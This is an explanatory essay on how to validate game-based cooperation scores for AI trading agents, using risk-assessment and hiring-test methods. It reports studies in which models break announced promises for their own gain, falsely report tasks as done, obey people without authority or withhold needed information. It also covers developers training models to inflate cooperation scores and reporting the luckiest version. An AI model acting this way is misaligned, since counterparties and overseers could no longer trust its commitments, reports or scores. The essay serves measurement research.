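The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of people who became violent that an instrument correctly flags against the share of others it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

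Suppose two agents that broke a major agreement had risk scores of 70 and 40, and three that kept theirs had scores of 60, 30 and 20. There are six ways to pair an agent that broke its agreement with one that kept it. The agent that broke its agreement has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour in 73 Samples Involving 24 827 People*, reviewed nine widely used instruments. About 24% of people in the samples offended during an average follow-up of roughly four years. The median AUC was 0.72 for instruments designed to predict violence, 0.74 for sexual offending, and 0.66 for crime in general. In the median sample for violence, 41% of the people classed as at higher risk offended violently, and 91% of those classed as low risk did not. The reviewers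 concluded that the evidence did not support using these instruments as the sole basis for decisions about detention, sentencing or release.

A cooperation score with an AUC of 0.72 would therefore be about as good at ranking agents as these instruments are at ranking people. That could be enough to decide which agents to monitor more closely, but it would be weak grounds for banning an agent without further investigation.

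The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so checking calibration takes a separate step, such as grouping the agents with a forecast of about 5% and counting how many broke an agreement.

### New places and later years

An instrument can lose accuracy when it is used in another country. In *Prediction of Violent Reoffending on Release from Prison* (2016), Fazel, Chang and colleagues developed an instrument, OxRec, using 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons, and tested it on another 10,226. It scored 0.74 on a measure of discrimination that is interpreted like an AUC but accounts for when people reoffended.

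Fazel, Wolf and colleagues later tested OxRec on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons, in *Prediction of Violent Reoffending in Prisoners and Individuals on Probation* (2019). OxRec still ranked people moderately well by their risk of violent reoffending within two years, with a discrimination score of 0.68. However, its predicted rates did not match actual Dutch rates until the researchers recalibrated it.

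Similarly, in hiring, the EEOC lets an employer rely on someone else's study if workers in both places perform "substantially the same major work behaviors" and no other difference is likely to affect validity much. For AI agents, such differences could include the penalties for breaking an agreement, the counterparties, and the tools the agent can use. A marketplace that wants to use a score validated elsewhere should at least collect outcomes for some of its own agents. If the score still ranks them well, adjusting the forecast rates may be enough. Otherwise, the marketplace needs a new study.

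Accuracy can also fall over time in the same place. *Cohort Bias in Predictive Risk Assessments of Future Criminal Justice System Involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) followed children from Chicago born in different years. Models trained on data from the older children systematically overpredicted how many of the younger ones the police would arrest between ages 17 and 24. Arrests had become less common, so people with similar histories faced a lower risk.

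The same thing could happen to an agent that hasn't changed. If a marketplace introduces automatic refunds in May, cancelling an order may become cheaper for everyone, and forecasts made in March will be too low. The EEOC sets no fixed expiry date for validity studies, but it tells employers to consider changes in the job and the labor market. For agents, these would be changes in the task and in the other agents they meet.

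### When serious violations are rare

In the samples that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, about one person in four offended. Serious misconduct by deployed agents may be much rarer, in which case a larger share of the warnings from an equally accurate test would be false.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 agent systems would seriously exploit a counterparty. A test flags 80% of these systems (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the others (its specificity).

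| | Would exploit | Would not exploit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 flagged systems, or 3.9%, would exploit anyone. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = p·sensitivity ÷ [p·sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)]

where p is the share of all systems that would exploit a counterparty (the base rate). With a base rate of 24%, the same test would be right about 56% of the systems it flagged. With a base rate of 1%, it would need a specificity of about 99.2% for half its flags to be correct.

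Even 80% sensitivity and specificity would be impressive. That performance corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88 if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a test with an AUC of 0.72, like the median violence risk instrument, could reach only about 66% for sensitivity and specificity both. At a base rate of 1%, about 2% of that test's flags would be correct.

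Such a test can still be useful if a flag leads only to a minor step, such as a closer check. In the table, 1% of all systems are exploitative, compared with 0.25% of those the test clears, and an investigator who checked the 2,060 flagged systems would find 80 of the 100 exploitative ones. Banning all the flagged systems would block about 25 harmless ones for each exploitative one. Testing the flagged systems again would help only if the second test made different mistakes, and an agent that misread the payoff rule the first time will probably misread it again.

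The calculation also depends on what the 1% refers to. If every agent breaks about 1% of its agreements, there is no small group of bad agents for the test to find. Researchers could then forecast each agent's violation rate over thousands of agreements instead of sorting agents into two groups.

### Many applicants, few models

Some of the rules for testing people are easy to follow with AI agents. A researcher can give every agent the same instructions and hide the game scores from whoever judges the agents' later conduct. Hiding the scores from the marketplace also matters. If the marketplace uses them to match high-scoring agents with more reliable partners, those agents may have fewer disputes because of their partners.

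Sample size is a much bigger problem, because a large employer may test thousands of applicants, while an AI study may have only a handful of different models. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to check MedQA, a benchmark built from US medical licensing questions. They matched each question to ten patient cases involving the same drug or diagnosis, and compared seven language models on the questions and the cases.

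| Model | Correct on MedQA | Correct on hospital cases | Correct on hospital cases when the matching MedQA answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the benchmark and the hospital cases as modest, but the correlation between the first two columns of results is about −0.06. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the true relation could be strong in either direction. GPT-4 also left many hospital cases unanswered, which may have lowered its result for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge.

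Every model did 1 to 14 percentage points better on hospital cases when it had answered the matching question correctly (last column). The benchmark therefore gives some information about which cases a model will get right, but this doesn't show that a buyer can use it to choose between models.

### Stable people, changing versions

Someone who takes a hiring test in March is recognizably the same person in June, but an AI purchasing agent may keep its name while its developer replaces the model and its owner rewrites the prompt. If those changes make the agent more aggressive, a wrong forecast for June is weak evidence about how well the March score measured the March agent.

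A study can deal with this by freezing each system for the whole period or by counting outcomes only until the first important change. Freezing gives cleaner evidence, but owners may be unwilling to keep an outdated agent in service. Stopping at the first change leaves less time to observe rare violations. A study can also test every new version as a separate case, although versions of one agent will resemble each other.

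A buyer usually wants to know about the next version of an agent, and the EEOC rule on borrowed studies is a sensible starting point. If the new version does the same work under similar conditions, the earlier study is relevant evidence. If the developer has changed the training or given the agent new powers, the buyer needs new outcome data before trusting the old forecasts.

### Developers who react to the scores

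Range restriction arises when a developer releases only the models that score well. An employer faces the same problem with applicants it rejects, but a developer can address it without releasing a dangerous agent. It can publish the scores of its withheld models, which would let researchers estimate S. It can also run low-scoring agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no real customers, and record how they treat other agents. Behavior in the sandbox may differ from behavior in deployment, so a researcher should first check that the two agree for agents observed in both settings.

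A developer that dislikes a model's cooperation score can also retrain the model on similar games until the score improves. If the model's contribution share rises from 40% to 80% but it breaks as many agreements as before, forecasts based on earlier models will be too optimistic. The range restriction formula can't correct this, because the model is still in the sample but its score no longer has the same relationship to broken agreements.

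Job applicants also practice for tests. The EEOC tells employers to offer reasonable opportunities for retesting but lets them keep the test secure. A developer can retest on a much larger scale. If it tests 20 equally cooperative versions of an agent, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. If the developer releases that version and reports only that score, buyers will expect better conduct than they get.

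A researcher can reduce both problems by testing the released version again with games the developer hasn't seen. The new test removes the 9 points that came from luck. If the developer has trained the agent on the familiar games, its score on the new ones will probably be lower. The researcher can then check which score better predicts whether the agent keeps its agreements.

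## How stable must a game score be before it can predict anything?

A developer that tests 20 versions of an agent and reports the best score benefits from luck. In a validation study, luck affects every agent's score and weakens the correlation between the scores and later behavior. How much it weakens the correlation depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is stable.

### Reliability limits the correlation

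The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the relation more than a century ago. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it in this form:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Suppose cooperativeness and keeping agreements have a true correlation of 0.5, the game score has a reliability of 0.6, and the record of agreements has a reliability of 0.7. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, or 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about 0.65.

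A weaker correlation takes more agents to detect. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 needs 29 agent systems, but about 72 if noise reduces the correlation to 0.32. Raising the game score's reliability to 0.9 would lower that number to about 48, while a reliability of 0.3 would increase it to nearly 150. Hedge and colleagues mention common guidelines under which a reliability of 0.6 is good, and a stricter one under which it must be at least 0.7, but no single minimum suits every study because a researcher with few agents needs a more reliable score than one with many.

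Reliability also depends on how much the test-takers differ. Hedge and colleagues gave students seven psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the color of a word that spells a different color. This effect is easy to reproduce, yet the average reliability of the measures across all seven tasks was only about 0.45, mainly because the students differed too little. The same could happen with agents. Suppose agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and noise has a standard deviation of 4. Reliability is then 100 ÷ (100 + 16), or 0.86. If developers train their agents to behave more alike and the standard deviation of true scores falls to 4, the reliability of the same game falls to 0.50.

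### Why one agent gets different scores

Running the same game twice is the easiest way to check stability, but it can be very misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model graded 20 responses twice. Because the grades didn't change, the reliability coefficient was 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 however inaccurate those grades were. An agent that repeats a memorized answer in a game would pass this check too.

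*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends checking separately whether results hold across repeated runs, equivalent wordings, and changes in technical settings and model versions. Repeated runs are needed even when a model's temperature (the degree of randomness in its output) is set to zero, because hardware rounding and unannounced updates can still change the answers.

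At least eight things can change an agent's score. Whether the resulting variation is noise depends on the claim.

| Source of variation | Noise for a claim about | Relevant to a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | long-run behavior | no lasting difference |
| Wording | messages from many companies | one company's fixed order form |
| Payoff scale | trades of every size | payments of a few cents |
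| Language | a multilingual marketplace | a marketplace that uses only French |
| Partner | dealings with a mix of agents | dealings with one known supplier |
| Number of rounds | contracts of mixed length | one-off sales |
| Scaffold (harness) | a model in any product | one agent system with fixed tools |
| Model version | a product line over several years | one frozen version |

Some of these effects are large. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, 6%, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Its average over ten rounds would poorly predict how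 it treats someone it will never deal with again.

### Splitting the variance

To find out how much each source matters, a researcher can use a crossed design, in which every agent plays under every combination of conditions. Suppose the only conditions are different wordings of one game. The variation in scores then has four parts:

- *Agent* (A): some agents cooperate more than others across all wordings.
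- *Wording* (W): some wordings raise or lower every agent's score equally.
- *Agent by wording* (AW): a wording raises some agents' scores more than others'.
- *Run to run* (E): the same agent plays differently when it reads the same wording again.

If each agent plays r games under each of w wordings, the reliability of its average score for ranking agents is:

A ÷ [A + AW ÷ w + E ÷ (w × r)]

Effects that are equal for all agents don't change the ranking, so W is missing. They do matter for forecasting rates or setting a threshold, and for those uses the researcher adds W ÷ w inside the brackets. With invented variances of 50 for A, 10 for W, 30 for AW and 60 for E, the results are:

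| Games per agent | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for forecasting rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 game | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 wording, 100 games | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 10 wordings, 10 games each | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The last two rows use the same number of games. Repeating one wording removes only the run-to-run noise, yet a researcher who reran those 100 games would find an agreement of 0.99. That figure would be right if deployed agents only ever encountered this wording. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that, in general, the coefficient depends on which conditions researchers want to generalize beyond.

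Averaging works for wordings because a researcher can sample many with the same meaning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that differences due to the model, temperature or scoring method don't shrink with more repetitions. It recommends averaging across these choices or reporting how much the result depends on them.

### Changing the units of the payoffs

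*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of scaling a game's payoffs, which should make no difference. Two agents play suspects under interrogation. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. Defecting always lowers an agent's own penalty, from 2 to 0 or from 10 to 6, but both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

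Multiplying every penalty by ten leaves all these comparisons the same. In standard theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number doesn't change its preferences, so the theory predicts no effect on cooperation. This prediction assumes that the agent cares only about the stated penalties and isn't influenced by how the numbers look. An agent might also care about the story or its instructions, which stayed the same when the penalties changed.

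Six models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied the original penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the games in five languages. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. This produced 12,000 pairs of players. The main analysis uses 10,000 of them, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because its provider had released it only as a preview.

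| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 65% | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

All six ranges were statistically significant. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 19-point range in particular is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeating its games at four of the scales changed its cooperation rate by less than 4 points each time.

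Changing the size of the penalties matters most for prediction when it changes the models' ranking. Grok was the least cooperative of the six models with the smallest penalties and the most cooperative with penalties twice the original size. The models' scores with the original penalties correlate 0.94 with their scores when penalties are doubled and 0.92 when they are multiplied by a thousand, but only 0.19 when they are divided by a hundred. Correlations from six models are rough, but the pattern suggests that rankings are more stable when penalties are ordinary whole numbers than when they are small fractions.

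Han and colleagues also broke down the variation in the five main models' average cooperation by source. Differences between models accounted for 45% of it. Another 18% came from models reacting differently to the scale and 17% from models reacting differently to the language, while the effect of scale common to all models accounted for only 6%. If we treat the languages and scales as samples from a larger set, these results imply a reliability of about 0.44 for ranking models by their scores in one language at one scale. Averaging over all 50 combinations of language and scale raises it to about 0.87. With a reliability of 0.44, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in the earlier example would appear as 0.28.

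The study has two flaws that affect what its scores mean. First, the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward, so this mistake may explain some of the differences between languages. Second, Qwen cooperated in 7% of rounds when told it was cooperative and in 80% when told it was selfish. The most likely explanation, according to the study, is that the story doesn't make clear whether a cooperative suspect helps its partner or the interrogators. If so, a low score for Qwen could mean that it was trying to cooperate with the interrogators.

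### Fixed defaults and responses to incentives

An agent can also have a very stable score because it does the same thing whatever is at stake. Huynh, Pham and colleagues looked for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), using a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a known probability p.

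With an equal split, each player contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep (1 − p) × 40. The group's average payoff is therefore higher with the equal split when p is above one half, and higher without contributions when p is below one half. When p is zero, contributions are wasted because there is no loss to prevent.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, and four also contributed at zero risk. Removing moral language from the prompt changed little. The researchers then told the agents that only their own cash payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions per player.

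| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the equal split at high risk, and only when the prompt stated the goal. Claude and Gemini distinguished no risk from some risk, which could reflect a strong dislike of losing everything. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain their behavior. When asked separately which strategy paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but still contributed the same amounts.

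The models did react to other players. When Huynh and colleagues paired them with scripted partners that gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player that always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half the variation.

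Suppose two purchasing agents both contribute 20 units in a game where the risk of loss is 90%. One always splits costs equally, and the other contributes only when the expected loss justifies it. Their companies then use them to share the cost of a backup server with other firms. Both agents pay if an outage would be very expensive, but only the equal splitter still pays its share if the server is nearly useless. A game played only at 90% risk would not reveal this difference, because both agents would get the same score. A supplier that wants its bills paid may prefer the equal splitter, but the company the agent works for may not.

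Models can respond to incentives in other games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game rose when the game multiplied contributions by a larger number. Unlike changing the units, this makes contributing more rewarding. Researchers can make both changes to test whether an agent responds to incentives. If it does, it should react to the larger multiplier and ignore the new units.

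### Profiles instead of averages

A cooperation score can vary between situations without the measure being defective. People cooperate considerably more with a fixed partner than with a new partner each round, as the human data in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) show, and this difference isn't measurement error. Most of the open models in that study either cooperated heavily in both conditions or cooperated more with changing partners. An agent that refuses to cooperate with cheats may follow a stable rule even though its cooperation rate changes with its partners.

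A researcher can check whether a difference in an agent's scores is stable by repeating each situation with new wordings. If the agent again cooperates more with fixed partners, the difference is probably a stable part of its behavior. If the difference disappears or reverses, it was probably noise or a reaction to particular words.

When an agent's scores differ consistently between situations, a separate score for each situation is more useful than one average. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. With partners that cooperate 90% of the time, its predicted cooperation rate is therefore 0.9 × 92.8 + 0.1 × 4.5, or about 84%. With partners that cooperate half the time, it is 49%. These are only first estimates, because partners also react to the agent.

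Even sensitivity to units could belong in an agent's profile. An agent that cooperates less when amounts are below 1 may also cooperate less when it handles payments of two cents, which would matter to a marketplace for such payments. The researcher would need to test the agent with amounts of that size, in the format the marketplace uses.

Each score in a profile needs enough games and wordings to be reliable on its own. This need not be expensive for small models. The payoff-scaling study cost less than $160, including pilots and failed runs.

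## Which outcomes of real agent interactions should the scores predict?

Validating a game score, even a reliable one, requires a well-chosen outcome for it to predict. Agents' records contain many possible outcomes, and the easiest to count is often a poor choice. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003), which condenses SIOP's hiring principles, tells employers not to choose an outcome because it is convenient.

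### Deficient, contaminated and unreliable outcomes

The US military long checked its aptitude test against recruits' training grades, which were credible, fairly reliable and easy to obtain. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) uses these grades to illustrate two faults an outcome measure can have. The grades were *deficient*, meaning they missed part of what mattered, because they came mainly from written tests and left out skills such as handling equipment. They may also have been *contaminated* by something irrelevant, because they may have depended more on verbal ability than the job did.

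Suppose a marketplace judges purchasing agents by the share of orders they cancel. An agent that never cancels but always pays two months late has a perfect record, so the outcome is deficient. Cancellations also rise when an agent's owner runs out of money, so the outcome is contaminated too.

Contamination is most harmful when the irrelevant factor also affects the test score. For agents, that factor is most likely to be capability. A weak model may misread both the payoff rule in a game and the delivery terms in a contract. Its low score would then seem to predict its cancellations even if its disposition affected neither the score nor the cancellations. A deficient outcome measure is most harmful when it omits the part that the score would have predicted.

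An outcome can also be *unreliable*. If one agent breaks 5% of its agreements in the long run and another breaks 10%, the second will have the worse record only about 61% of the time after 20 agreements each, but almost always after 500 each. Noise in the outcome weakens correlations just as noise in the game score does. For example, Marine riflemen's scores with one automatic weapon had a retest reliability of only 0.20 and correlated 0.18 with an aptitude score. By Spearman's formula, perfectly reliable weapon scores would have correlated about 0.40 with the aptitude score.

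### Eight candidate outcomes

The table compares eight outcomes that a study could use. The matches in the last column are based only on resemblance, so each is a hypothesis to test. Resemblance helped games predict donations in the human studies.

| Outcome | What to log | How it can mislead | Closest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept | Who promised what to whom, any release, and what the agent was able to do | Forgotten or impossible promises look like betrayal | A game with announcements before the choice |
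| Agreements reached | All negotiations, including failures, and each side's limits | Some deals are worse than no deal | Ultimatum game |
| Joint surplus | What every term is worth to each side | It rises with skill and leaves out third parties | Bargaining over several terms |
| Division of gains | The price and each side's limits | It rewards hard bargaining | Dictator and ultimatum games |
| Overuse of a shared resource | Total capacity, each agent's use and its workload | Busy agents look greedy | Fishing game with a limited stock |
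| Honest disclosure | What the agent knew, what its partner asked, and what it was allowed to reveal | Keeping a secret may be its duty | Information-sharing game |
| Retaliation | The order of events and who broke the agreement first | Punishing cheats can protect cooperation | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| Harm to outsiders | Prices and losses for people outside the deal | The agents' own records may not show it | Pricing game with customers |

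An agent may fail to fulfil a promise for several reasons, which makes commitments hard to score. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in a simulated workplace chat. The agent promised a colleague to do something later, such as book a room, and in most versions somebody then cancelled the request. When a co-worker with no authority over the promise cancelled it, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs, because it was obeying the wrong person rather than cheating. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, mostly because it forgot them. A simple count of fulfilled promises would also record the opposite mistake as good conduct. When the colleague who had asked for the action called it off, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs.

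The owner's rules also affect how an agent responds. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request raised GPT-6.1 Sol's share of correct responses from 50% to 81%. A study that doesn't record such policies could mistake a difference between companies' policies for a difference between agents.

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" will fail if nothing starts it up again the next day. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to requests like this in *Empty Commitments*. Without any tools, four small open models made an impossible promise or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9% of their responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the small models when they run and what they remember cut these failures nearly in half, so many of the failures occurred because the models lacked information about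 their own setup. To distinguish such failures from promises an agent could have kept but didn't, a researcher needs a record of each agent's tools, memory and schedule.

Counts of agreements reached are easy to collect but do little to distinguish strong models. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 agents negotiate prices with a simulated partner. The leading models nearly all closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained from it. *TERMS-Bench* also included negotiations in which no price suited both sides. If a seller needs at least $100 and a buyer can pay at most $80, the right result is no deal, and an agent that agrees anyway has failed its principal.

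To measure the gains from a deal, a researcher must know what it is worth to each side. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $60. A sale at any price in between creates a joint surplus of $40, and a price of $70 gives the buyer $30 and the seller $10. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) points out that the price only divides the surplus, while other terms can increase it. If faster delivery costs the seller $5 and is worth $15 to the buyer, agreeing on it raises the surplus to $50. A researcher can't calculate either surplus from a log that contains only the price, and companies have good reason to keep their limits secret.

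Joint surplus also depends on skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how often agents agree, how many rounds they take, what share of the possible surplus they realize, and how much of it remains after the penalty for delay. More capable models realized more of the surplus. A cooperation score that partly measures capability would therefore predict joint surplus even if cooperativeness had no effect on it.

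Silence and retaliation are hard to interpret. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some of the eight models withheld information that others needed, although sharing was free and the instructions were to maximize the group's success. In deployment, the same silence could be correct. A purchasing agent, for example, should not reveal the highest price its owner would pay. An agent that never retaliates may simply be weak. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest whose organizers counted discouraging antisocial behavior as a cooperative skill, and agents scored lower in scenarios that required it.

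### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how much the evaluation of an agent can depend on which outcome is measured. Anthropic, which develops Claude, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees.

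Anthropic ran four markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants exchanged real goods to honor the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, that their agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets.

Random assignment removes an important source of contamination. Someone with a good snowboard to sell will do well whichever model negotiates, but here the models were assigned at random. Anthropic could also compare results for the same person, or the same item, under different models.

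| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | No |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | 4.05 against 4.06 | Essentially identical |

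Opus might seem the better trading partner to someone who looked only at completed deals, but the greedier one to someone who looked at prices. The fairness ratings show no difference.

The price advantage reflects bargaining skill more than cooperation. When an Opus agent sells an item for $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more, and their joint gain stays the same. The median price was $12, so the difference isn't trivial. But high prices are a poor measure of good or bad conduct, because an agent that gets them serves its owner well by taking more from its partner. The estimates also cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus found better opportunities.

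The number of deals is a closer measure of cooperation, because both sides usually gain from a voluntary trade, but it also counts bad purchases. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. An average of 4 could come from fair deals or from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, so the average distance from 4 would have been more informative. Participants also may not have noticed that a weaker model cost them money. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku market. Some could have been right, since getting an item they really wanted may matter more than saving a few dollars.

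Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic had recorded those prices in the interviews. Without that record, a researcher might have attributed the difference to the agents' tactics.

Anthropic did not score the agents in cooperation games beforehand, and a comparison of two models could not validate such a score. A validation study can still borrow the random assignment and the record of each owner's limits.

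### The chance to defect

An agent that never had a chance to cheat has not shown that it is cooperative. Suppose agents A and B each make 100 agreements. A could gain by breaking 4 of them and breaks 2 of those 4, while B could gain by breaking 60 and breaks 6 of those 60. A broke fewer agreements, but it cheated at 50% of its opportunities and B at only 10%. Because A had only four opportunities, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 7% to 93%, which is too wide to tell yet which agent is worse.

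Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, calculated rates of this kind for nine models in six games. Each agent learned what it had publicly announced and what the others had announced, and then chose its real action in private. Because the payoffs were known, the researchers could list every situation in which breaking the announcement would help or hurt the agent and the group. They then calculated:

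exploitation rate = breaches of a given kind ÷ situations in which that kind was possible

Models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of all scenarios. When they could gain by departing at the group's expense, they did so 38.4% of the time. When they could gain by departing without hurting the group, they did so 72.9% of the time. A single rate of broken promises would mix these two kinds of behavior.

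The games also differed in whether they allowed selfish breaches. The public goods game did, but a game about going to a crowded bar did not, so a model that committed none there had not demonstrated restraint.

These rates are probably weak evidence of how agents treat promises they choose to make. The researchers assigned the announcements and prompted each agent to maximize its payout. Shi and colleagues expect models to break self-chosen promises too, but an agent might take those more seriously.

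In deployment, researchers have to search the records for opportunities to break an agreement. A purchasing agent has a reason to cancel when a cheaper offer arrives after it places an order, and a selling agent can cheat when the buyer pays in advance. The opening claim about cancellations would be more informative if it covered orders where a cheaper offer appeared before delivery.

An agent can create its own opportunities to cheat, for example by insisting on advance payment. If it then fails to deliver, its rate of cheating per opportunity reflects the failure but not its role in creating the opportunity. Researchers should therefore also report the number of opportunities, and base the main rate on those that arise from events outside the agent's control, such as a change in the market price.

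### Actor, partner and pairing

An agent's record also depends on whom it deals with. Psychologists separate these influences with the social relations model. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks* (2026) gives a version for ties between people in different households, and *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) draws on the same tradition to study pairs of AI agents. In its simplest form, the model is:

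outcome for i with j = overall average + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + pairing effect of i and j

The actor effect is how agent i behaves across all partners, and the partner effect is how others behave toward agent j. The pairing effect is the part of i's behavior toward j that is particular to that pair.

Suppose three buying agents each deal equally often with three selling agents. The table gives the share of orders that the buyers cancel.

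| Buyer | Seller X | Seller Y | Seller Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 6% | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| C | 7% | 9% | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 5% | 7% | 12% | 8% |

C's actor effect is 12 − 8 = +4 points, and Z's partner effect is also +4, perhaps because Z often delivers late. From these effects alone, we would expect C to cancel 8 + 4 + 4 = 16% of its orders from Z. C cancels 20%, so the pairing adds another 4 points.

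A cooperation score for buyers should mainly predict the actor effect, which is a buyer's own tendency across sellers. Raw records can hide this effect when buyers deal with different sellers. When buyers A and C deal equally with sellers X, Y and Z, A cancels 4% of its orders and C cancels 12%. If A instead did 90% of its business with Z and C did 90% with X, with the rest going to Y, A would cancel 5% and C about 7%.

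Researchers can estimate actor and partner effects only if agents have several partners in common. If every buyer had a single seller, nobody could tell a bad buyer from a bad seller. Researchers also need many dealings between the same two agents to separate a pairing effect from chance. When a company runs several agents, they could follow the household version of the model and estimate an effect for the company as well as for each agent.

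Pairing effects occur between language models. In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds. A model that treats announcements as binding could do well among models that do the same and badly in a mixed market, even though its disposition hasn't changed.

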